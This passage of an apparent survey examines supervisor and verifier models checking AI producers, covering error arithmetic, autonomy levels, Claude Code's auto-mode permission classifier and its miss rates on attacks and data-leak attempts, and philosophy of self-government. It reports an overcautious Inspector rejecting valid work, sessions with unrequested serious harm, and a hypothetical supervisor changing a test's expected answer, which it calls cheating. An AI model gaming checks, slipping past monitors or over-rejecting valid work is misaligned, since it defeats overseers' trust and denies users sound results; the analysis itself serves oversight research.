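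Retraining the verifier on the producer's latest work helps only if the new labels identify faults the verifier missed. Shao and colleagues' automatic procedure labels a proof fully correct if no run of the verifier finds a fault that meta-verification confirms. If every run misses a fault, the proof is labelled correct, and training on it may make the verifier more likely to miss similar faults. The experts' contest grades show that the final model was very good despite this risk, but they do not measure how often faulty proofs were labelled correct.

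Ordinary programs make systematic errors too, even when they only compare an answer with a key. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. *DeepSeekMath-V2* used the same method. It compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the group's average r̄ and divides by the standard deviation to get the advantage:

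Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / sd(r).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the answer key lists 0.5 and the grading program accepts only that form. The model writes eight correct answers, two as "0.5" and six as "1/2". The average reward is 0.25, so the two accepted answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the six others get −0.58. The model therefore learns to avoid "1/2", even though it is correct. If all eight answers are written as "1/2", every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that question.

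Many developers expect errors in a group to average out, which requires them to be independent. Xin measured their correlation in 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model and found it to be 0.53. The group then carries as much information about the verifier's errors as

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent answers. The errors clustered most for answers such as roots, intervals and symbolic expressions, and hardly at all for answers with units.

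Xin trained no model on these rewards, and differences in question difficulty may explain some of the clustering. Swapping one of four rule-based verifiers for another reversed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups, though this comparison would miss errors that all four share. Earlier studies that Xin cites suggest that the pattern of errors matters. Plesner and colleagues found that corrupting up to 15% of verdicts at random lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, while Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors could make training stall or collapse, depending on which answers the verifier got wrong.

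## How long a checked system can run without a person

A checker that misses some errors can still let a system work longer without a person if it catches enough others and does little damage to good work. How much longer depends on how often a single step goes wrong, whether anything later corrects the mistake, and when the designers require the system to stop and ask.

### Five levels of autonomy

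*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the user's role. Its example is an agent asked to help someone understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | In the example |
|---|---|---|
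| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a page on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the work, and the user can edit the agent's part or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user about sources and direction |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for things like a password or approval of an important step |
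| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the report alone, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level of autonomy, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unattended has much more autonomy than a very capable agent that must ask before every action.

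One proposed test of autonomy lets the agent try a set of tasks alone, then allows a standby user to help a little more in each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level of autonomy. A supervisor model could raise a system's level on this test by improving its work, because the system would then need less help from the user.

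The "user" in this scheme is whoever makes the initial request, which may be a model. Suppose a supervisor model divides a job into parts, gives them to a producer one at a time and approves each before assigning the next. The supervisor is then the producer's user, which limits the producer to level 4 at most. The person who gave the supervisor the job may only watch, which puts the pair at or near level 5. Adding the supervisor has therefore made the pair more autonomous, even though the producer itself is less autonomous than before.

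A model that only checks, such as the evaluator behind Claude Code's /goal command, has an effect similar to a user's, although it isn't strictly a user because the request came from a person. It stops the producer from deciding for itself that it has finished, and the person no longer has to read every answer.

### How a checker changes the length of a run

Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single uncorrected error ruins the task. The chance of getting n steps right is then pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate the number of steps H at which the chance of success falls to s:

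H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of finishing falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) = 69 steps.

Now let a checker review every step before the next one begins. The check and the revision that follows it repair a share r of the bad steps and spoil a share q of the good ones. The probability that a step ends up right is

p′ = (1 − q) × p + r × (1 − p).

This is the earlier formula for one round of self-correction, applied to a step instead of a whole answer, with 1 − q as the confidence level and r as the critique score. If the checker repairs 70% of errors and spoils 0.1% of good steps, then

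p′ = 0.999 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.996,

and the chance of finishing falls to one half after about 173 steps. If it spoils 1% of good steps, the system does worse than with no checker at all.

| Checker | Step accuracy | Steps until a 50% chance of finishing | Steps until a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 69 | 10 |
| Repairs 70%, spoils none | 99.7% | 231 | 35 |
| Repairs 70%, spoils 0.1% | 99.6% | 173 | 26 |
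| Repairs 70%, spoils 1% | 98.7% | 53 | 8 |

Spoiling good steps matters so much because there are 99 good steps for every bad one. The checker breaks even when it adds as many errors as it removes, or q × p = r × (1 − p), which happens here when it spoils about 0.7% of good steps. If the producer improves until it errs on only 0.1% of steps, the same checker must spoil less than 0.07% of good steps to be worth having. A second pass would probably help less than the first, because the checker's misses tend to be correlated.

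These figures are based on the assumptions that the error rate stays constant throughout the run and that nothing later corrects a mistake. Experiments on long tasks have tested both.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and all the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

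Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the input or the model's earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more errors when the history contained more errors. Very large models were nearly perfect after an error-free history, so length alone had little effect on them, but their accuracy also fell as the researchers added errors.

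For a model like this, the arithmetic probably understates the value of a good checker. Replacing a wrong step also removes it from the input for later steps, which makes further errors less likely. A loop that keeps every rejected draft in the input, as *Self-Refine* does, may lose some of this benefit.

Qwen3 models with reasoning mode switched on did not have the problem, and their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. A constant error rate may therefore be a fair approximation for reasoning models, at least on this simple task.

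In another test, the researchers measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 additions.

Telling the models to verify the previous total at each turn, and recalculate it if necessary, gave mixed results. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra text used up their input limit sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Showing a model only the most recent turns worked better. That is possible here because the latest total contains everything the next step needs, but many real tasks depend on details from much earlier.

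### Whether agents recover later

An agent can also notice a mistake several steps later and repair it. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B did this on two tests of tool use, with a stronger model judging the records. The agent later corrected about 19% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in about 14% of the runs that contained any. If we apply the 19% to the example of a 1% error rate, the system has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 85 steps instead of 69.

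Stronger models also have trouble recovering from their own errors. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks of 60 or more steps across several applications. The researchers put each agent back into the middle of its own failed runs without telling it that anything was wrong. The best models recovered in 21.7% to 23.7% of cases and noticed the error in at most 37.7%. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks from a clean start, but it never recovered from a planning error without a hint. These rates probably understate recovery in ordinary use, because failed runs leave out the mistakes that agents corrected as they worked.

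Most of the failures came from bad decisions that produced no warning on the screen. *ASIWorld* (2026), which placed agents in a survival game, found the same difficulty. Most agents eventually recovered when the game reported an error, such as an invalid building site, though often after much trial and error. When the game gave no signal, they overlooked details they had read earlier or left out the last steps of a job. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, likewise finds better results when self-correction has some external grounding.

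Designers can make recovery easier by saving the state of the work. In *AgentRewind* (2026), Zhuang, Chen and colleagues describe software that records the agent's input and environment together at regular checkpoints. The agent can return to a checkpoint and try again, using information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates across several models. The method works only if the software can restore the environment, so it could undo a change to a file but could not recall an email already sent.

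### A million steps without an error

The longest error-free run in these experiments used no critic. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution began to fail at around six disks.

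In Meyerson and colleagues' system, each call to the model chooses a single move. The software collects several answers for each move and accepts one when it is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), then the accepted move is right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The table applies this to the earlier error rate of 1%.

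| Required lead | Wrong moves accepted | Steps until a 50% chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | 69 |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | 6,800 |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 673,000 |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 67 million |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote lets the system run about 99 times longer, whereas the checker that repaired 70% of errors let it run only two and a half times longer. Voting works without the model having to recognise a mistake, as long as the right move is the most common answer and the votes do not share the same errors.

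The model, GPT-4.1-mini, made an error on roughly one move in a thousand. When each move had to win by three votes, it completed the puzzle without a wrong move, though one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The software also discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Discarding these answers helped mainly by reducing shared errors. When the researchers kept them and repaired their format, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if their errors were independent.

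Sinha and colleagues gained very little from voting in their running-total task. Their results may differ from those of Meyerson and colleagues because Sinha's votes all came from the same conversation, including its mistakes, while Meyerson's each started from a short prompt.

People did much of the work for the million-step run in advance. They put a correct strategy for the puzzle in every prompt, made one move the unit of work, and specified what information each call should pass to the next. They could set the required lead sensibly because they knew the exact number of steps and the right answer to each, and could measure the error rate on a sample. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test how reliably a model carries out a plan. Even the second Fermat formalisation, which no researcher steered, began with a list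 of milestones.

The researchers have also tried having models vote on how to divide up a task, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. Extending the method to open-ended work such as writing a report is harder because the votes have to match. Larger steps make this worse because each call involves more decisions, so two correct answers agree less often and the computation needed for voting rises exponentially.

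### How long people let agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause, and that users were giving the agent less freedom than it could handle. This fits Feng and colleagues' distinction between autonomy and capability. But turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and it does not measure whether the work was right.

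We can't directly compare how long a system runs without a person to the task lengths in capability tests. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Those hours measure the difficulty of the task, and the model might need much less time.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action. They may also be giving the agent harder work that needs more correction.

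Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded, so this is weaker evidence than a test with known answers.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), while people most often interrupted to correct something or supply missing technical context (32%). A supervisor model with no more information than the producer could not have supplied that context or known which approach the user preferred. Some of the human involvement in these sessions therefore went beyond checking, and such a model could not take it over.

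### Permission to continue

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most of its subscription plans. Before the agent takes an action that could do harm, a separate classifier model judges whether the action is safe and within what the user has authorised. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent usually looks for another way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

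*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. That default asked for approval of every file change and every command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), and users approved 97% of these requests (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Much of the ninefold increase must therefore come from no longer stopping for approvals that users nearly always gave.

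Anthropic has published several error rates for the classifier. The first three rows of the table are for an earlier version of the classifier, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes.

| Test | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from staff sessions | Blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Let 17% through |
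| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Let 5.7% through |
| Dangerous commands from a study with 1,053 paid testers | Let 11% through |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Let 12% through at first, 7% after changes |

The 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. In the study with paid testers, one approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the classifier. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. But they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

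Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of this gap.

Even at a rate of 0.4%, false blocks add up over a long run. If the blocks are independent, a session has a 50% chance of at least one after 173 harmless actions. This matches the figure for the good checker above because both systems get 99.6% of steps right. However, one error ruins the task in that calculation, while after a false block the agent usually just has to try again.

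The classifier also checks only whether an action is allowed, not whether the work is correct. If an agent writes `range(n)` where it needs `range(n + 1)`, the edit isn't dangerous and the agent has permission to make it, so nothing about it should trigger the classifier. Auto mode removes pauses but does not lower the error rate per step. If the agent gets 1% of steps wrong and nothing else checks them, its chance of completing 69 steps without an error is about 50%.

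In the most impressive case in Vorwerck's account, an agent at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and delivered three proposed code changes. Nuro uses such agents to improve its driving software's scores on tests that people chose. The agent did have another check, because the score after each experiment showed whether it had made progress.

The users in that account kept some decisions for themselves. An engineer at the software company Gusto approves each action by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure. Engineers at Nuro and the healthcare company Garner Health approve any message before Claude sends it to other people. In Feng and colleagues' terms, these users are still approvers, but for far fewer actions than before.

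### Who decides when to check

A supervisor can catch mistakes only in the work it checks, so someone has to decide when it runs. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* alternates Creator and Inspector in a fixed order because Claude Opus 4.7 alone got about one proposal in ten wrong. If errors were independent, ten proposals in a row would all be valid only 35% of the time at that rate.

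The agents make many choices within this fixed order. The Creator decides how to structure and train each material model, and the Inspector's verdicts determine the number of revisions. In one version of the system, the Inspector could also run numerical tests of the physical rules, but it was instructed to do so only when unsure. The table gives the share of accepted models that were physically valid.

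| Language model | Creator alone | With Inspector | Inspector with optional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 60% | 83% |

Each percentage covers about 120 material models, so Opus's rise from 90% to 95% is a difference of about six models and could be chance. Kimi's gains are larger. The Opus Inspector was also overcautious without the tests, as 97% of the proposals it rejected were valid. Rejecting a valid proposal does less harm than spoiling a good step would, because the Creator gets another attempt and may well produce another valid model. The Inspector added about 25 cents to the cost of an Opus run.

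A model that decides for itself whether to test a proposal may skip a test it needs. When tests were optional, Opus usually ran one or two, but in a few cases it was wrongly confident that a proposal obeyed a rule and did not test it. Kimi tended to run either all the tests or none. The designers made the tests optional because they wanted to measure what the language models could do by themselves. A working system does not have that purpose, so its software could run every test on every proposal.

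Checking every step of a long run may use too many resources. *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026) instead runs a check when the agent takes up a new goal, after an action fails, and after the agent's surroundings change significantly. This improved success in every combination the researchers tested. The designers of the Creator and Inspector expect that a future Creator could call the Inspector only when needed, if the Creator could judge reliably enough whether its own proposals obey the rules.

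## Whether feedback between models amounts to self-government

A system could run for weeks, decide for itself when to check its work, and still be following someone else's instructions to someone else's standard. A long unattended run is therefore weak evidence that the system governs itself. People who think that mutual correction makes models self-governing seldom spell out why, but the argument seems to need three premises:

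1. Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that feedback corrects.
2. Two models that correct each other form a feedback loop of this kind.
3. A system that corrects its goal-directed behaviour from within is autonomous.

If all three premises are true, a producer and a supervisor become autonomous as soon as a developer connects them. The first is more than eighty years old and comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

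### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) sought an account of purpose that would cover both animals and machines. They considered only how an object and its surroundings affect each other, not what happens inside the object. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to another object or event. They admitted that this definition was vague and largely meaningless as a practical test, but kept the concept because they found it useful. In this sense, a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose but a clock doesn't, because a clock's movement isn't directed towards any final condition, even though people build clocks for a purpose.

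The torpedo works by negative feedback, sensing how far off course it is and steering to reduce the error. Positive feedback, as in some electrical amplifiers, adds to the original signal instead of correcting it. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, since signals from the goal must direct it at some time. They also count a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful, even though it is too fast for the frog to correct midway. They reserve "teleological" for behaviour controlled throughout by the remaining error.

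A household thermostat fits this description. Some recent writers on AI accept this and hold that agency is nothing more than feedback, and requires neither desire nor consciousness. On their view, a thermostat has only a little agency, because it regulates temperature but can't change its own setting. A white blood cell chasing a bacterium has more, because some of its feedback loops adjust the targets of others. A language model that answers once and stops has none, but it would gain some if someone put it in a feedback loop.

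According to the online essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an open-loop system can carry out a plan but can't change it in light of the results, so somebody else has to improve the system. A closed-loop system receives its results as input. A closed-loop paperclip machine could detect that it was making fewer paperclips than possible and adjust itself, if it had circuits able to use the information. The essay therefore suggests restricting AI that can modify its own behaviour without a human in the loop. This is a good argument that loops can improve performance without a person, but a designer still chose the machine's goal of making paperclips.

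Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the 1943 definitions were far too broad. They defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, so an object that stood still while others moved around it would be behaving. Taylor restated negative feedback as an arrangement in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it and oppose that behaviour. A compass needle seems to qualify, because it swings back to north after a push. He also doubted that anyone could identify an inanimate object's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

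Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, where they said that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. They imagined a car following a man to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a person or a mechanism was steering. But they conceded that it seemed desirable to call a compass needle's return to north purposeful. Wimsatt later observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* that objections like Taylor's mainly targeted the treatment of objects as black boxes, and that the concept of feedback itself had received too little scrutiny.

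Examining the internal mechanisms of a compass and a thermostat does reveal a difference between them. Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, notes that the magnetic field alone determines where a compass needle comes to rest, much as the wind determines the direction of a weather vane. A thermostat has an internal reference value, so the same reading can lead to different actions. At 19 degrees, it turns the heating on if the setting is 20 and leaves it off if the setting is 18. But von Glasersfeld adds that the user always sets the reference value in mechanical and electronic devices, from thermostats to automatic pilots.

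Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, doubts that any purely mechanical condition can separate goals from states of rest. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any side and returns there after a push, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. One proposed remedy is to require at least two independent restoring forces, like the kidneys and muscles that together keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back, but adding the magnet surely didn't give the pendulum a goal. After considering several more conditions, he concludes that they leave out value. The behaviour has to benefit something, such as a creature that contains the system or a person who uses it. A marble and bowl become part of a goal-directed system when someone uses them to test whether a table is steady,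 even though the marble moves as before.

Self-correction loops support Bedau's view. Repeated review brought Llama-3-8B to the same accuracy whether its first answers were all wrong or all right. If we judged the loop's goal only by the state it returns to, that goal would be a middling test score. We say the goal was correct answers because the researchers asked for them.

The first premise is therefore acceptable if "goal" means something a thermostat can have. A richer kind of goal requires more than feedback. The rest of the argument must use "goal" in the same sense as the first premise, and if that is the thermostat's sense, the third premise implies that thermostats are autonomous too.

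### Whether a supervisor's comments are feedback

The 1943 account requires signals from the goal. In the example of the Python function that leaves out n, a harness provides such a signal when it runs the function and reports that it returned 10 instead of 15, because the report gives the margin of error. A supervisor that only reads the code and labels it correct provides another network's guess about whether the function meets the goal.

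A model's opinion of an answer can still carry information about the goal when the task contains everything needed to check the answer, as with a Boolean formula or a proof. Whether the answer meets the goal then depends only on the text, so a model can use the text to judge how far off the answer is. If the question is about last week's share price, the models can't learn whether an answer is correct by exchanging comments unless one of them looks up the price.

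A comment posted under *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* makes a related distinction between autoregressive and closed-loop systems. If a model's output simply becomes its next input, the system is autoregressive, because each output depends on the earlier ones. In a closed loop, something must also evaluate the output against an objective and feed the evaluation back as input. By this test, two chatbots making conversation are not a closed loop, but a producer and its supervisor are, because the supervisor returns an evaluation. The essay itself notes that two open-loop systems can easily combine into a closed one.

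So the second premise is right about the structure. But the loop steers towards whatever the supervisor accepts, which may differ from what the user wanted. In the loop that reviewed answers about medical images, most of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted, so runs that failed the user counted as successes by the supervisor's verdicts.

Another commenter describes how such a loop could entrench an error. Suppose a chatbot researches the facts in its answers, trains on the results, and filters out training data that conflicts with what it has found. If it once accepts a false claim, it will discard the text that could have corrected the mistake, even though the feedback is working as designed.

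Feedback can also fail by overcorrecting. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that turns too far, receives a stronger signal to turn back, and swings wider each time until it misses its target. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. A supervisor model that criticizes every answer does similar harm by sending correct work back for revision, although in language models the usual result is lower accuracy rather than growing swings.

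### Coping alone and maintaining oneself

The third premise depends on what "autonomous" means. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, reviewed uses of the word in artificial life, a field that studies life by trying to build it. They found no agreed definition, only a shared concern with self-governance, which the word's Greek roots suggest. They sorted the uses into two groups.

The first group covers behavioural autonomy, a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with an environment. A system can have it even if a designer decided what the system is and what it is for. Most engineers who use the word this way mean that a robot works without ongoing human intervention, although some have applied it even to a remotely controlled Mars explorer. Others require the system to satisfy goals or generate them. Froese and colleagues advise reading "goal" in such definitions as a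 loose metaphor, and quote one author who holds that a thermostat has an overriding concern with what to do next. They object that so many things count as autonomous in this sense that the concept could become meaningless.

Constitutive autonomy is a stricter standard. It requires that the processes making up a system depend on one another for their existence and together set the system apart as a unit. The usual example is a living cell, whose reactions produce the membrane and the other components that keep the reactions going. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. All robots of the time failed to meet this standard, because their continued existence as units did not depend on how they operated.

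A producer and a supervisor can have a good deal of behavioural autonomy, but they have almost no constitutive autonomy. If a developer removes the supervisor, the producer's network remains unchanged on the disk. Neither model's continued existence depends on the quality of their work. The developer who wrote the harness also set the system's boundary by deciding that these two models belong together. A system that repaired its own software and earned the money for its own servers would come closer to constitutive autonomy.

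There may be steps between feedback and self-government. Froese and colleagues suggest a scale that runs from negative feedback through homeostasis, in which a system holds its internal conditions steady, to autopoiesis. They think the terms need sharper definitions before anyone can use the scale for measurement. They also mention a proposal by Barandiaran and Moreno that autonomy grows as a system generates more of its own constraints. The manager model in the hospital programming team did this on a small scale when it wrote safety requirements for the other eight models. But the researchers had decided that the program must catch 95% of sepsis cases.

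Self-maintenance also seems to leave out part of what people mean by self-government, which is deciding how to live. A bacterium maintains itself without ever considering whether to live differently, while a patient whose body depends on machines can still decide how to spend the day. To explain this part of autonomy, philosophers have looked at how an agent relates to its own motives.

### Endorsing a desire, and the regress

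In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) distinguishes wanting something from wanting to have a certain desire. *Frankfurt's Theory* gives his example of a psychologist who treats addicts and, to understand her patients, would like to feel a craving for drugs without wanting to take any. Her wish is a second-order desire. If she also wanted the craving to move her to act, her wish would be a second-order volition. Frankfurt argues that persons have such volitions, and he calls a creature without them a "wanton". A wanton may be very clever at getting what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

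Comparing the producer to a source of impulses, and the supervisor to the part that endorses or rejects them, fails for an ordinary checking loop. A supervisor's comment that "the count stops one short" is a judgement about code, and a wanton could make it, because wantons can reason about how to reach a goal. The permission classifier in Claude Code comes closer, since it checks whether the agent should be doing something at all, but the standard it applies is what the user has authorised.

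A second difficulty is that the producer and the supervisor are separate models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) contrasts a person overpowered by her own motives with a president who takes orders from the army. Philosophers find it hard to say what makes a motive external to the person who has it, because we can't point to two decision-makers as we can in the political case. A producer with a separate supervisor looks like the political case. If the supervisor can overrule the producer, then one model governs another, and we need a further reason to treat the supervisor's verdict as the pair's own point of view before calling the pair self-governing.

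Frankfurt's account also faces a regress. If a first-order desire is mine only because a second-order desire endorses it, we can ask what makes the second-order desire mine. A third-order desire would raise the same question. Engineers face the same problem when they ask what checks a supervisor model, and adding another model to supervise it doesn't solve the problem, because that model would need checking too.

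*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) sorts the replies into two families. Structural accounts, such as those of Frankfurt and Michael Bratman, appeal to an arrangement of attitudes to stop the regress. Frankfurt argues that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no higher-level question remains. Bratman gives a similar role to long-term plans. Procedural accounts, which the paper associates with Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, focus on how a person forms or assesses her attitudes.

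Checking loops have a stopping rule, but a limit of three rounds ends the process without committing anyone to the last verdict. A structural account of autonomy would require a standard that stays with the supervisor and shapes its conduct across many situations. A developer can replace a standard set in a prompt by editing a sentence. A standard learned in training is more durable. The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, for instance, was strict about proofs because experts had taught it to be.

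The strictness came from experts, but that doesn't settle whether the model governs itself. On strict versions of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the coherentist view, a person governs herself if her motives agree with her higher-order attitudes, however she acquired them. A model with stable, general standards of its own might then qualify, if it has anything that deserves to be called a desire. Procedural accounts require that a person be able to question her attitudes. If her upbringing left her unable to do so, she would be governed by her "programmers", a term the encyclopedia uses figuratively. A language model has literal programmers, and on these accounts the test is whether it can examine what they gave it and change its mind for good reason.

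Suppose a supervisor may rewrite its own tests. The function returns 10, the test expects 15, and the supervisor can end the loop by having the function corrected or by changing the expected answer to 10. Changing the expected answer would be a free revision of the standard, but it would also be cheating, because the request was to add the numbers from 1 to n. If the request had left it unclear whether to include n, the same change might have been justified. Freedom to revise a standard therefore counts towards self-government only if the supervisor uses it in response to reasons, and in this example those reasons come from the user's request.

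People also answer to reasons they did not invent, so that alone can't disqualify the model. Questioning the request is closer to self-government than anything in the loop between producer and supervisor. A model might tell the user that the function already exists in a library, or that the sum won't solve the user's actual problem. Capable assistants sometimes do this, and one model can do it alone.

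### Whether agency can emerge from the interaction

So far the argument has looked for self-government in the supervisor. The emergence view denies that it has to be located in any one part. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, make the case with a definition that already excludes the thermostat. A system has what they call functional agency if it meets three conditions:

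- It can generate actions towards an objective, using information from its environment.
- It can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
- It can adapt when that relation changes, so as to keep up its performance.

A thermostat fails the last two conditions for functional agency. If someone rewired its heating switch to turn on a cooler, it would keep the cooler running as the room got colder. Functional agency comes in degrees, and Miehling and colleagues rate a language model low. The model has learned correlations between prompts and responses, and it adapts only by using what is in its context.

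Miehling and colleagues argue that a system can have far more agency than its parts. Tools let a model act on the world and observe the result, and a model that keeps reducing its prediction errors might learn what causes what. When several agents tell one another how confident they are, each can calibrate its confidence against the group's, as people do when they work together. The group might then notice and reconsider its own mistakes, even though no member was built with that ability. Miehling and colleagues draw these mechanisms from neuroscience and psychology, and present them as possibilities that designers would have to make room for, not as automatic results.

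Evidence from actual teams is mixed. A group of models can behave in ways its members don't when working alone, but in the sepsis task this often meant leaving faults for others to fix, unless the manager had named a safety lead.

Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means, or finding one's own way to a given goal, from autonomy in ends, or generating the goal. Functional agency involves only autonomy in means. But they argue that if one agent divides up a task and assigns part of it to another, the second agent's goal has come from inside the system, so the pair has some autonomy in ends that neither agent had alone. As the chain of assignments grows, the person's original request constrains each new subgoal less.

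Suppose a shop owner asks for more sales. One agent turns this into collecting email addresses, a second into making visitors register before they see any prices, and a third starts designing a registration page that is hard to leave. Nobody outside the system chose that last goal, and the owner might be appalled by it. This seems to be a kind of independence, but it is less clear that it is self-government, because each agent took its goal from the one before and none evaluated whether the result was worth pursuing. If the owner cancelled the request, the subgoals would no longer serve a purpose. A single agent that writes itself a plan also sets its own subgoals, so the argument does not depend on having a second model.

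A supervisor could watch for this drift. Miehling and colleagues think people can't review every subgoal at the speed and scale that developers intend, but they also point out that using another agent as the monitor brings back the original problem. One remedy they suggest comes from the economics of contracts, where the right to decide in situations the contract doesn't cover is called residual control. Agents might hold this right for urgent, local or routine decisions, while people keep it for value judgements, unfamiliar tasks and anything irreversible.

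A prompt never specifies everything, and whoever fills the gaps sets part of the supervisor's standard. In Anthropic's sample evaluator loop, the models restricted the program to whole numbers, which the user's request had left open. The models made this decision because the user hadn't, and the user could make it instead by adding a line to the request.

### Agency as something people grant

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to reject the search for agency inside a system, whether in one model or in the interaction of several. They argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another, not a quantity that an individual has more or less of. This status depends on the situation and on who will have to answer for what happens.

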